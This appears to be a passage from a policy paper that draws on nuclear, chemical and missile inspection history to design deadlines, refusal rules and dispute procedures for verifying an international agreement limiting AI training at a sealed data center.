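Inspectors have to reach the pod quickly but can wait to look inside. Once people from two custodians can see every door and panel of the closed pod, nobody can swap its trays unnoticed, so the host can take a day to dispute what the inspectors may see. At the example site, where an inspector is always on duty, one hour is enough to start such a watch.

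The chips can keep computing behind the watched door, so the wait still needs a limit. If the parties will tolerate as much unverified work as one pod could do in 30 days, the host can keep *m* pods closed for about

*t* = 720 / *m* hours.

The formula allows three days for ten pods, one day for 30 pods and about four hours for all 175. A host that shuts inspectors out of the whole building should therefore face a much shorter deadline than one that objects to a single pod. The 24-hour limit for one pod is stricter than the formula requires, because a host could otherwise use up the whole allowance on one dispute.

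Copying a finished model out of the pod could take only minutes, so the host should disconnect the data lines as soon as a delay begins.

### Routine visits, special inspections and the Additional Protocol

Under the IAEA's ordinary rules, the host gets a day's or a week's notice of most routine inspections, and inspectors may go only to agreed points in the plant, which protects the rest of the plant. A host could easily hide a reopened rack within a day. The agency's unannounced visits are harder to prepare for, but they are also limited to places the state has declared.

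For suspicions outside those places, the standard agreement lets the agency request a special inspection if it considers the state's information and explanations inadequate. The agency must consult the state at once, and the state has to agree to the extra access. If the state disagrees, the matter can go to arbitration, or the agency's board can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and demand it without waiting for the arbitrators. The agreement sets no specific deadlines for these steps. The procedure protects the host's secrets well but allows almost no surprise. The agency has rarely used this power. Romania invited a special inspection in 1992, after its communist government had fallen, and North Korea refused one the following year.

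After Iraq was found in 1991 to have built a secret nuclear program alongside its declared one, member states negotiated the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the model text and lists the 144 states where the protocol was in force at the end of 2025. These include China and the United States, although the recognized nuclear powers choose which of its measures to accept.

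Under the protocol, access normally requires at least 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already at a site for an inspection or a design check, they can ask to see any other place there on two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The notice must be in writing and give reasons. If the agency has a question about the state's declarations, it must let the state answer before requesting access, unless waiting would defeat the purpose of the visit.

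Unless the state agrees otherwise, access takes place only during regular working hours. This rule would suit a data center poorly, because a site that runs all night has no reason to admit inspectors only by day. If inspectors gave 24 hours' notice at 5 p.m. on a Friday, they might not get in until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later. One crew could restore seven racks in that time. Inspectors can avoid this delay by timing their notice better.

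The protocol allows fewer excuses for refusing access close to declared nuclear material. The state must give access to any place on a nuclear site. At certain other locations, such as factories that make centrifuge parts, a state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency "without delay, through other means". An equivalent rule for the example site would allow no substitute for examining a sealed pod, but would accept one for inspecting an office or a warehouse elsewhere.

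The state can also ask for managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the agreement. It may do this to protect commercial information, to meet safety or security requirements, or to prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons. The limits must not prevent the agency from obtaining credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared material or activity. That is a sensible standard for any substitute, because it lets the host choose the method but still requires it to provide that assurance.

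Delays can also begin long before a visit. Under the protocol, a state has three months to reject an inspector whom the agency's board has approved. If the state doesn't respond, the inspector counts as accepted, whereas the standard agreement requires the state to accept explicitly. The state must also issue any visa within a month, and it must allow repeated visits over at least a year. Without such rules, a host could block an inspection by not acting on an application.

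### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory at short notice (Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), *Chemical Weapons Convention*). The inspected state has no right to refuse. OPCW carries out the inspection, and only inspectors specially designated for this task may take part (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Annex on Implementation and Verification*).

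Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accusing state sends its request, with the evidence for its concern, to the Director-General and the 41-member Executive Council of the treaty's organization. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of the council's members (31) vote to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, instead requires 30 votes in favor from a council of 51 before an inspection can go ahead.

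The accused state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team arrives at the point of entry. The remaining deadlines run from that arrival.

| Hours after arrival | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| 12 | The host has begun recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 | Talks at the point of entry about the perimeter have ended |
| 36 | The team has reached the perimeter, where it can watch the exits |
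| 108 | The team has access inside the perimeter |

The accusing state draws the inspection perimeter at least ten meters outside any building. The host can propose a different perimeter, but it must enclose the whole area requested. If the two states still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the host's proposed perimeter, that perimeter becomes final. The inspectors then have up to 84 hours on site unless the host agrees to more.

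Once inspectors are inside, the host may manage their access by removing papers, covering equipment, logging off computers, and limiting chemical tests to showing whether banned substances are present. In exceptional cases, it can admit only one inspector to a room. If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to clear up the suspicion in another way.

Some of these measures would defeat the purpose of a visit to a data center. Covering the computers hinders inspectors little in a chemical plant, where computers are incidental, but in a pod they are what inspectors have come to see. Random selective access, in which the host limits how many rooms inspectors may enter but the inspectors choose which, would suit a pod better. If inspectors could examine two of a pod's eight racks under this rule, they would have a 25% chance of including a single altered rack,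 and a 79% chance of including at least one if four were altered.

As a compromise, the treaty has inspectors secure the perimeter early and negotiate access to the inside later. This works for chemical weapons because a production line is hard to move and leaves residues. It would be less effective against model theft. Inspectors may check vehicles leaving the site but not people, so someone could walk out with the model on a portable drive.

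No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although members have accused each other of violations. Cuba, for example, has accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay. A government that requests an inspection has to make a formal accusation, may reveal what its spies know, and can expect the accused state to retaliate with its own request. If inspectors find nothing, a guilty state can present the result as proof of innocence. Governments can also take gentler steps, such as asking for clarification privately or through the organization. The longer states go without requesting an inspection, the more dramatic the first request would seem, and analysts have long worried that challenge inspections will stop deterring anyone.

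An AI agreement could reduce this problem by requiring practice inspections. Once a year, each host might have to admit a full challenge team to a randomly chosen pod, without being accused of a violation. Inspectors and guards would learn the procedure, and a real request would look less like the start of a crisis.

### The 24 days in the 2015 Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers added a deadline to the Additional Protocol. If the IAEA suspected undeclared nuclear activity somewhere, it first had to explain its concern and ask Iran for clarification. If Iran's answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access in writing, and the deadline ran from that request.

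Iran and the agency then had 14 days to agree on access or another way to resolve the concern. If they did not agree, a Joint Commission had seven days to advise on what Iran should do. The commission's eight members were Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, and its advice needed five votes. Iran then had three days to comply, which brought the total to 24 days.

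The five Western members could therefore outvote Iran, Russia and China together. They lost that advantage when the United States left the deal in 2018, leaving only four of them. The dispute procedure was designed for a particular set of allies and rivals, and it no longer worked once one of them left.

Critics of the deal argued that 24 days gave Iran time to clean up. Its defenders replied that uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove, and they had a good precedent. In 2003 Iran for months kept IAEA inspectors from taking samples at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran and renovated the building in the meantime. When the inspectors took samples that August, they still found particles of enriched uranium.

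A technician who removes a cable and restores the original trays may leave a scratch or a missing log entry, but nothing as distinctive as enriched uranium dust. The table applies the estimate of nine hours per rack to each rule, assuming one crew works unobserved and without pause.

| Access rule | Notice or longest wait | Racks restored | Main protection for the host's secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
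| Additional Protocol, during a visit | 2 hours | 0 | Managed access |
| Additional Protocol, otherwise | 24 hours | 2 | Managed access, with substitutes at some locations |
| IAEA routine, sensitive material | 24 hours | 2 | Visits only to agreed points |
| IAEA routine, other material | 1 week | 18 | Visits only to agreed points |
| Chemical challenge inspection | 5 days | 13 | Perimeter talks and managed access |
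| 2015 Iran deal | 24 days | 64 | Iran may propose other means |
| IAEA special inspection | No limit | No limit | The state must agree, or the board must intervene |

The wait also gives an illegal training run time to finish. A host with 70 altered racks needs 23 days to perform 10^25 operations, so it could finish the day before the Iran deal's deadline. With 280 racks it needs 5.7 days, so the deadline for chemical inspectors would fall less than a day before the run finished. Only the protocol's two-hour rule suits a data center without major changes, and it works because inspectors are already on the site.

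### Iraq from 1991 to 1997

After the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give inspectors unconditional access. In June 1991, a team looking for calutrons, large magnetic machines that enrich uranium, tried to enter a barracks at Abu Ghraib. Iraqi officials turned the team away on June 23 and June 25. When they let the team in on June 26, the equipment was gone. Two days later, inspectors found a loaded convoy leaving another site near Fallujah. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots, but the team photographed the trucks. Iraq then admitted to the enrichment program, and the inspectors had the equipment destroyed.

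The three-day delay was long enough to remove heavy machinery from a barracks. The program would have stayed hidden if the inspectors had not found the convoy carrying the machinery.

The best-known standoff came that September. Inspectors in Baghdad found documents on Iraq's nuclear weapons program, and Iraqi officials seized some of them. When the inspectors refused to hand over a second set, Iraq held them in a parking lot for four days. Iraq gave way after the Security Council threatened to act. The inspectors already had the evidence, and the threat came only months after a war.

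The inspectors were in a weaker position in July 1992, when Iraq kept them out of its agriculture ministry. They watched the building for more than two weeks but left after team members were attacked. Iraq later let in a team drawn from countries that had not fought in the Gulf War. That team found nothing of interest, and nobody could establish what had been removed while the building was unwatched. A joint watch at a pod door would have the same weakness unless the host guaranteed the watchers' safety and the cameras kept recording after the watchers left.

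In October 1997 Iraq ordered the American inspectors to leave, and in November it expelled them. The United Nations withdrew nearly all the others so that Iraq could not choose its inspectors by nationality. The whole team returned about a week later, after Russian mediation. Iraq had complained of spying, and American officials acknowledged in 1999 that the complaint had some substance. Letting a host replace individual inspectors gives it some protection against spies without forcing a rival state to rely on inspectors from other countries, as a right to exclude all of that state's nationals would.

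### North Korea in 1993 and 2002

North Korea accepted full IAEA inspections in 1992. Its declaration of plutonium did not match the inspectors' measurements, and in February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two places at Yongbyon that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear program. On March 12 it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal on June 11, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

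The special inspection never took place. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze the known plutonium facilities, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. Without access to the waste, they could not work out how much plutonium North Korea had made before 1992. North Korea's military objection may have been sincere, but it offered inspectors no other way to find out.

The freeze collapsed in December 2002. North Korea first asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. From December 21, it removed seals itself and disabled cameras at the reactor, a store of about 8,000 used fuel rods and the plant that could extract plutonium from them. It then ordered the inspectors to leave, which they did on December 31. On January 10, 2003, it announced that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect the next day, arguing that only one day of the old notice period remained. It tested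 a nuclear device in October 2006.

The seals made secret diversion difficult, and the world knew within hours of their removal that the freeze was over. Other governments then had almost four years before the test but failed to prevent it. At the example site, the equivalent warning could be as short as 28 hours. An AI agreement should also forbid a state from pausing its notice of withdrawal and restarting it later with a single day left.

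### Iran from 2006 to late 2026

In January 2006 Iran removed IAEA seals from enrichment equipment at Natanz and two other places while inspectors watched. The agency had used the seals to monitor a suspension of enrichment that Iran regarded as voluntary. Iran had told the agency beforehand that it would remove them, and routine inspections of its nuclear material continued. The following month it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and by April it had announced its first enrichment to the level used in power reactors. Removing the seals openly revealed a change of policy without destroying the inspectors' record of the material.

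Iran's restrictions in 2021 did more harm to that record. That February it again stopped applying the protocol, which it had followed since the 2015 deal took effect, and withheld camera recordings, including those from Karaj. The promise of talks then helped it avoid criticism. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran*, Western powers dropped a planned rebuke in September after Iran agreed to prolong some monitoring and invited the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, to Tehran. Grossi visited more than two months later and told the IAEA's board that the negotiations had been inconclusive. A promise to discuss access should therefore not pause the deadline.

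In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said they made up about a third of the core group assigned to the country. The safeguards agreement lets a state do this, so no single rejection counted as refusing an inspection. But the IAEA lost people who knew the plants well. This supports letting the host of the example site exclude an accepted inspector only for misconduct.

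After the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, Iran allowed inspections at some sites but not others. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo on September 9. Ahmadova (2025) reports in *IAEA urges Iran to allow full verification of nuclear material* that inspectors then gained access, with advance notice, to almost all the undamaged facilities. They could not enter the bombed sites, which they most needed to see. In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, Najafi (2025) blamed the situation on the attacks.

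A second war began on February 28, 2026. In June, Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead after a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Inspectors had not returned to the bombed sites by mid-November. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes an inspection of the Bushehr power plant on September 12–15, and Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that inspectors went nowhere else that quarter. They had missed about 17 checks of the highly enriched uranium, based on the agency's goal of one check a month.

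The agency is in an even worse position at a newer enrichment plant in Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit for the first time on the day the 2025 strikes began. The Associated Press reports that the agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors can compare whatever they eventually find at the bombed sites with an old inventory, but they never made one for this plant. The example site would have the same problem if the host refused entry before the baseline inspection, so no pod should start work until that inspection is complete.

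Both sides have a serious argument. Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and asked for assurances that inspection information would stay confidential. *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, reported that Iran considered it "irrational" to expect normal inspections under attack. In November Najafi said that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

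France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States took the opposite position in September in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026), a joint statement to the IAEA's board. They acknowledged that safety concerns had affected inspections, but cited the agency's view that no technical or safety reason still barred access. They also argued that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). The agency has since encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures". That seems the most practical way forward, because neither side has to concede the legal argument first.

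### The end of New START inspections

The pandemic stopped New START inspections in March 2020. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt, citing a treaty clause for exceptional cases. It argued that Western sanctions, closed airspace and visa problems kept its inspectors from reaching American bases. The United States denied that these barriers existed and in January 2023 declared Russia in violation of the treaty.

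The following month, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and then asking to inspect them. In June the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors as a countermeasure. By the time the treaty expired in February 2026, each side had given up about 100 inspections.

An exemption that began as a health precaution lasted almost six years, as the reasons given for it changed. Russia's complaint about travel would have been easy to test if the treaty had required each side to keep flights and visas available. An AI agreement should set a date on which any exemption lapses and require a new request for each pod the host wants to keep closed. Resident inspectors would also help, since they don't need a flight or a new visa for each visit.

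### Whether refusal should count as a violation

Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume that an uncooperative state is hiding a substantive violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that an agreement could make the lack of cooperation a procedural violation. The argument for severity is that a cheat will otherwise choose the cheaper offense. Let *d* be the chance that inspectors would find the evidence if they got in, *C* the cost to the host of a proven violation and *R* the cost of a refusal. A guilty host prefers to open the door only if

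*R* > *d* × *C*.

If inspectors recognize half of all altered racks, the penalty for refusing an inspection must be more than half the penalty for a proven violation. Otherwise, a host that has altered a rack does better by refusing. Delay lowers the chance of detection. After nine unobserved hours, that chance may be close to zero, so the host can then admit inspectors with little risk.

Honest hosts sometimes refuse inspections too. A pod may be running a military project unrelated to the agreement, or the inspector may be a spy. The IAEA's standard agreement allows for such cases. If a state concludes that unusual circumstances require extended limits on access, the state and the agency must promptly arrange another way for inspectors to do their job, and the Director General reports the arrangement to the board.

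This example uses invented numbers to show when a refusal is good evidence of cheating. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the host is cheating. In peacetime, an honest host refuses 2% of requests and a cheating host refuses 50%. After refusing, an honest host rejects a reasonable substitute 10% of the time, and a cheating host 90% of the time. When the host is under attack, it refuses 50% of requests whether or not it is cheating, and the rates for rejecting substitutes stay the same.

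| Situation | Probability of cheating after a refusal | After the host also rejects a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 57% | 92% |
| Under attack | 5% | 32% |

When a host state is under attack, its refusal of an inspection is no evidence of cheating, because honest and cheating hosts would both refuse. Rejecting a substitute for the inspection is stronger evidence, though perhaps weaker than the table indicates, since a government that expects bombs may distrust substitutes too. The strength of the evidence also depends on the inspectors' terms. If they would accept one person viewing the hardware with sensitive parts covered, secrecy is a poor explanation for a refusal. But an honest host might refuse if they insist on photographing everything.

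A refusal does not prove hidden training, but the agreement can still make refusal itself a breach. The breach would be automatic once a deadline passed, because everyone can see whether inspectors were admitted. Any conclusion about whether the host was hiding something would depend on which substitutes for the inspection it had rejected. The unverified chip-hours would count against the host's allowance even if the refusal was honest, because the rival still could not tell how the chips had been used.

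To protect secrets, the host could be allowed to keep up to three pods closed to inspectors for 72 hours without giving a reason, provided that it disconnected their data lines, switched off their power and let the custodians watch the doors. At the earlier estimate of $41,000 a pod per day, this would cost the host up to about $370,000. A host with a real secret would lose some computing time, while one in the middle of a forbidden training run would have to stop it. The exemption should not apply to a pod already under investigation for suspected tampering, because switching off the power could destroy evidence.

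That rule would be unfair in a war, because a rival could force the host to choose between idling its machines and breaching the agreement by threatening the site. The agreement could suspend the rival's right to enter while its forces were attacking or openly threatening the host, but keep the secretariat's. Inspectors from states outside the conflict would continue the visits where they could do so safely, and the secretariat would keep their findings to itself until the threat had passed, so that nobody could use them to choose targets. Iran objects to the IAEA as well as to the countries that bombed it, so a host under attack might reject even these visits. If the equipment survived, the seals and taps could still record events on site and send out hashes for inspectors to check later.

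## Who settles a dispute and what follows from the ruling

If a host turns inspectors away because it fears an attack, a rival that suspects a hidden training run will rarely believe that explanation. The agreement therefore needs fixed steps for settling disputes, starting with a conversation between engineers and ending with withdrawal. The steps below are suggestions for the example site.

| Step | Who may start it | Who decides | Can the accused block it? | Time allowed |
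|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical talks | Any custodian | Engineers from both sides, by agreement | Yes | 1 day |
| Standing commission | Either state | The host and the rival, by agreement | Yes | 4 days |
| Expert panel | Either state or the secretariat | Three neutral experts, by majority | No | 14 days |
| Political vote | Either state or the secretariat | A council of member states, without the two in dispute | No | 3 days |
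| Arbitration | Either state | Three arbitrators, by majority | No | 90 days |
| Countermeasures | An injured state | That state alone | No | Until the breach ends |
| Withdrawal | Any member | That state alone | No | 12 months' notice |

The host can prevent agreement at the first two steps, but an unsettled case moves up when the time limit expires. The panel decides only what happened, and the council decides how to respond. Arbitrators deal with money and the meaning of the treaty. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful step, such as suspending one's own obligations, that a state takes to push another back into compliance.

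The first four steps take 22 days. A host with enough altered racks could finish a hidden training run in that time, so the disputed pods should stay disconnected from the start of the case. The agreement could let a rival disconnect up to 11 pods by filing a complaint, but require the secretariat's consent for more, so that a complaint alone couldn't shut down the site.

### Commissions that work by agreement

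The nuclear powers have mostly relied on the second step. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM treaty, set up a Standing Consultative Commission where the United States and the Soviet Union would discuss compliance and any situation either side considered ambiguous. The treaty set no deadline and gave neither side a way to outvote the other. Each country sent a commissioner, an executive officer and a delegation, and the commission had no power to impose sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017).

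The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the INF treaty, created a similar body, the Special Verification Commission. Article XIII of the treaty, reprinted in Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016), obliges the two sides to meet if either asks. According to a history of the American inspection agency published online by the Federation of American Scientists, the two senior representatives took turns presiding and could send technical questions to working groups. They kept the discussions confidential but could publish the results. The commission first met within a week of the treaty's entry into force, but the two countries did not agree on its procedures until December 1988. By then inspectors had made more than 200 visits, so an AI agreement should settle such procedures before the first seal goes on.

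New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission was supposed to meet at least twice a year. In November 2022 Russia postponed a session in Cairo the day before it was due to open, and the commission never met again. The United States cited the missed session when it declared Russia in violation two months later.

These bodies suit problems that both sides want to solve, because no outsider learns any secrets and neither side can be outvoted. But they are little help against a government that would rather keep the weapon than the treaty. Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that the United States repeatedly raised its suspicions about a Russian missile from 2013 and convened the INF commission in 2016, but made no progress. The 2016 session was the commission's first since 2003 (Tabirian 2016, *INF Special Verification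 Commission Session Held This Week*). The United States left the treaty in 2019. The arms control analyst Krepon (2019) guesses that Russia's generals wanted to recover what Gorbachev had given away in 1987, and that Putin agreed.

### The missiles at Votkinsk

The INF treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the larger SS-25. The factory at Votkinsk had made both, and American inspectors lived at its gate. The United States built CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railcar, to tell the two missiles apart without opening them. It would measure the length and diameter of a missile's second stage. The two governments signed detailed rules for it in December 1989, and American engineers installed the X-ray source the following January, according to a chapter of a history published by the Federation of American Scientists.

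In February the Americans declared the machine ready. The Soviets disagreed and raised questions about the storage of the magnetic tapes, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. They also worried that the X-rays might affect the solid fuel or reveal details of the missile's design, as Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015).

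On March 1, 1990, a railcar carrying a missile came out of the factory. The inspectors measured it by hand and asked for a scan, and the Soviets refused. The two sides agreed to put the railcar in a building inside the American compound, where both watched it while their governments talked. The Soviet defense ministry, the factory's customer, fined the factory for late deliveries. Lifflander writes that the Soviets told the Americans the fines had reached $27,000 and half-jokingly asked for help paying them.

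On March 9 the Soviets announced that the railcar was leaving. The American commander protested, had photographs taken, and asked under a treaty provision for the canister to be opened. The Soviets removed the lid, and the inspectors saw three stages, which suggested a permitted SS-25, since the SS-20 had two. The missile then left without a scan. Two more left the same day after inspectors checked them by hand, according to another chapter from the Federation of American Scientists.

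Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, and the two governments sent a joint team of experts to the factory. In five days the team agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan do what the 1989 rules required. By the end of the month the machine was scanning missiles. The United States called the episode an "ambiguity" rather than a violation, which presumably made it easier for the Soviet government to give way.

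Several things helped end the dispute within a month. The joint watch kept the first missile in view, looking inside the canister answered the most urgent question, and the experts could change the procedure. The sides had argued over who decides when an instrument is ready. An AI agreement can settle that in advance by naming an acceptance test for every tap, camera and seal, and the people who judge it.

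### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. This made it harder for either side to build a radar network that could guide a defense of the whole country. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* (Gertz, 1985) reports that in July 1983 the United States detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, and raised the matter in the treaty's commission. The Soviets answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

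Soviet officials knew that the radar contradicted the treaty. The arms expert Vitaly Katayev wrote in a December 1986 note, since published by the National Security Archive, that it did so because its antenna faced inward to cover a possible missile route from the northeast. Publicly, Moscow made countercharges. *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, another internal Soviet paper in the National Security Archive, points to a new American radar at Thule in Greenland, and Soviet officials also complained about one planned for Fylingdales in England.

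The commission could not decide who was right, and many in the Reagan administration wanted to scrap it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. In 1987 the Soviets let American visitors tour the radar site, an extraordinary concession at the time. *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk*, a Los Angeles Times editorial, suggested that the tour might be a way to acknowledge a mistake without saying anything. In July 1988 Moscow offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years (Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*). That promise would have restricted President Reagan's planned missile defenses, and Washington wanted the radar gone without conditions.

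That August, a formal review of the treaty ended in failure. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988* shows that the American delegation had instructions to record its position on the main disputes but not to negotiate over them. When the Soviets refused to dismantle the radar, the United States said new nuclear arms agreements would be "impossible" until they did. It also threatened to declare a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to end the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

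In October 1988 the Soviets halted construction of the Krasnoyarsk radar and offered to turn the site into a space research center. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said the dispute had become a matter of "face" and the Americans were determined to extract a confession. In private, American officials were more flexible. *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* (Office of the Historian), a memo to Secretary of State George Shultz, described the most plausible outcome as the Soviets dismantling the radar and salvaging part of the investment, while both governments issued a joint statement on the treaty.

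Gorbachev dropped the conditions in a letter to President Bush in September 1989. On October 23, Shevardnadze publicly admitted that the station was an "open violation" and said the leadership had taken four years to sort the matter out (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*). Demolition had begun by May 1990 (Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

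Moscow gave way mainly because it wanted a treaty on long-range weapons and could not get one while the radar stood. A new leadership that could blame its predecessors must also have helped. Public pressure may have delayed the concession. The Christian Science Monitor's *What matters at Krasnoyarsk* argued at the time that Moscow would refuse to yield as long as Washington loudly accused it of a violation, and that the commission was the right place to settle the dispute. But the case had already been before the commission for years, and Moscow's own experts had conceded the violation internally with no visible result.

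The United States could wait six years because the radar was unfinished and satellites could watch it. A hidden training run would be over long before such pressure worked, so settling a dispute at the example site can't depend on a change in the host's politics.

### Findings by the IAEA's board

Unlike these commissions, the IAEA can rule against a state without its consent. Under the agency's statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who sends the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. The board decides by a majority of those present and voting, so abstentions don't count. If it finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct the problem and reports the case to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also cut off the agency's assistance and suspend a state's membership privileges.

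The standard safeguards agreement sets a lower bar for going to the Security Council. The board can do so if the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion, even if the board hasn't concluded that the state diverted material. It must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. This would be a good standard for sealed computers, because proof of what the chips did may never turn up.

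The board has no deadline for acting. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, but did not vote to report the case to the Security Council until February 2006. On June 12, 2025, it again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day. Israel must have started planning the attack much earlier, but a state that knows a finding may precede an attack has one more reason to fight the finding.

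Only the UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and each of its five permanent members has a veto. When the IAEA's board reported Syria to the Council in 2011 over a suspected secret reactor, the Council took no action. A report would be even less useful against the United States or China, since either could veto measures against itself.

### Why arbitration stops short of those findings

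The standard agreement also provides for arbitration if the state and the agency disagree about what the agreement means or how to apply it. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a third to preside. If one side has not named an arbitrator within 30 days, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to name one. Either side can also ask the president to name the third arbitrator if the first two have not chosen one within another 30 days. Decisions need two of the three votes and bind both sides.

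The clause excludes from arbitration any dispute over a finding by the board that it cannot verify the absence of diversion, or over any action the board takes on that finding. Without the exclusion, a state could delay a warning to the Security Council for months by demanding a tribunal. The arbitrators would also have to second-guess a judgment about risk rather than interpret a text. Because of the exclusion, an accused state has to defend itself before the board, which is a political body.

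An AI agreement should copy that division. In the first 30 days, before the tribunal was fully appointed, the full example site could perform 10^25 operations about 25 times. But arbitration would suit a claim for lost computing time, or a disagreement over whether a new kind of cable counts as a data line. No state appears to have taken a safeguards dispute to such a tribunal, so how quickly one would work in practice is unknown.

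### Chemical weapons and the Iran deal

A dispute under the Chemical Weapons Convention begins with a request for clarification, which the other state must answer within ten days. The Executive Council can forward the request and have experts examine the answer. For decisions of substance, the council normally needs two-thirds of its 41 members, or 28 votes. It can ask a state to fix the problem by a set date and refer the case to the conference of all members, which can suspend the state's rights. The conference did this to Syria in April 2021, by 87 votes to 15, after investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons. In grave and urgent cases, the council can take the matter directly to the United Nations, where it faces the same vetoes as the IAEA.

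The 2015 Iran deal included a way around those vetoes. Any participant could take a complaint to the Joint Commission, which normally worked by consensus and had 15 days to settle it. Foreign ministers then had another 15 days, and a three-member advisory board could give a non-binding opinion. The commission then had five more days, after which a complainant that still saw "significant non-performance" could stop keeping its own promises or notify the Security Council.

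After the notification, the Security Council had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the old United Nations sanctions on Iran lifted. Without one, the sanctions would return automatically, a mechanism known as snapback. Any permanent member could end the relief by vetoing the resolution, but Russia and China could not protect Iran on their own because the return of the sanctions was not subject to a veto.

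France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent the notification on August 28, 2025. On September 19, four of the council's 15 members voted to continue the sanctions relief and nine voted against. A Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the deadline failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on the night of September 27. Iran, Russia and China refused to recognize them.

Snapback let any complainant restore UN sanctions without Iran's consent, but it could be used only once. The European governments had to use it before it expired in October 2025, and afterward they could no longer offer to hold off in return for inspection access. The United States tried to trigger it in 2020, but 13 of the Security Council's 15 members rejected the attempt because the United States had already left the nuclear deal. For AI hardware, it might be better to make benefits expire at short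 intervals. If export licenses for new chips lapsed every 90 days unless the suppliers renewed them, states could respond to a quarter of poor compliance without ending the whole agreement.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) applies several of these ideas to AI. The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold used for the example site, and require monitoring of any above 10^22. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would make decisions by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, subject to either country's veto. Its head could tighten thresholds in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

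Any member with credible information could ask for a challenge inspection. Once the council agreed, the host would have 24 hours to grant access. Meanwhile, officials from other members could search vehicles leaving the site. They could also search people, which the chemical weapons rules don't allow. Both the accused and the accuser would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

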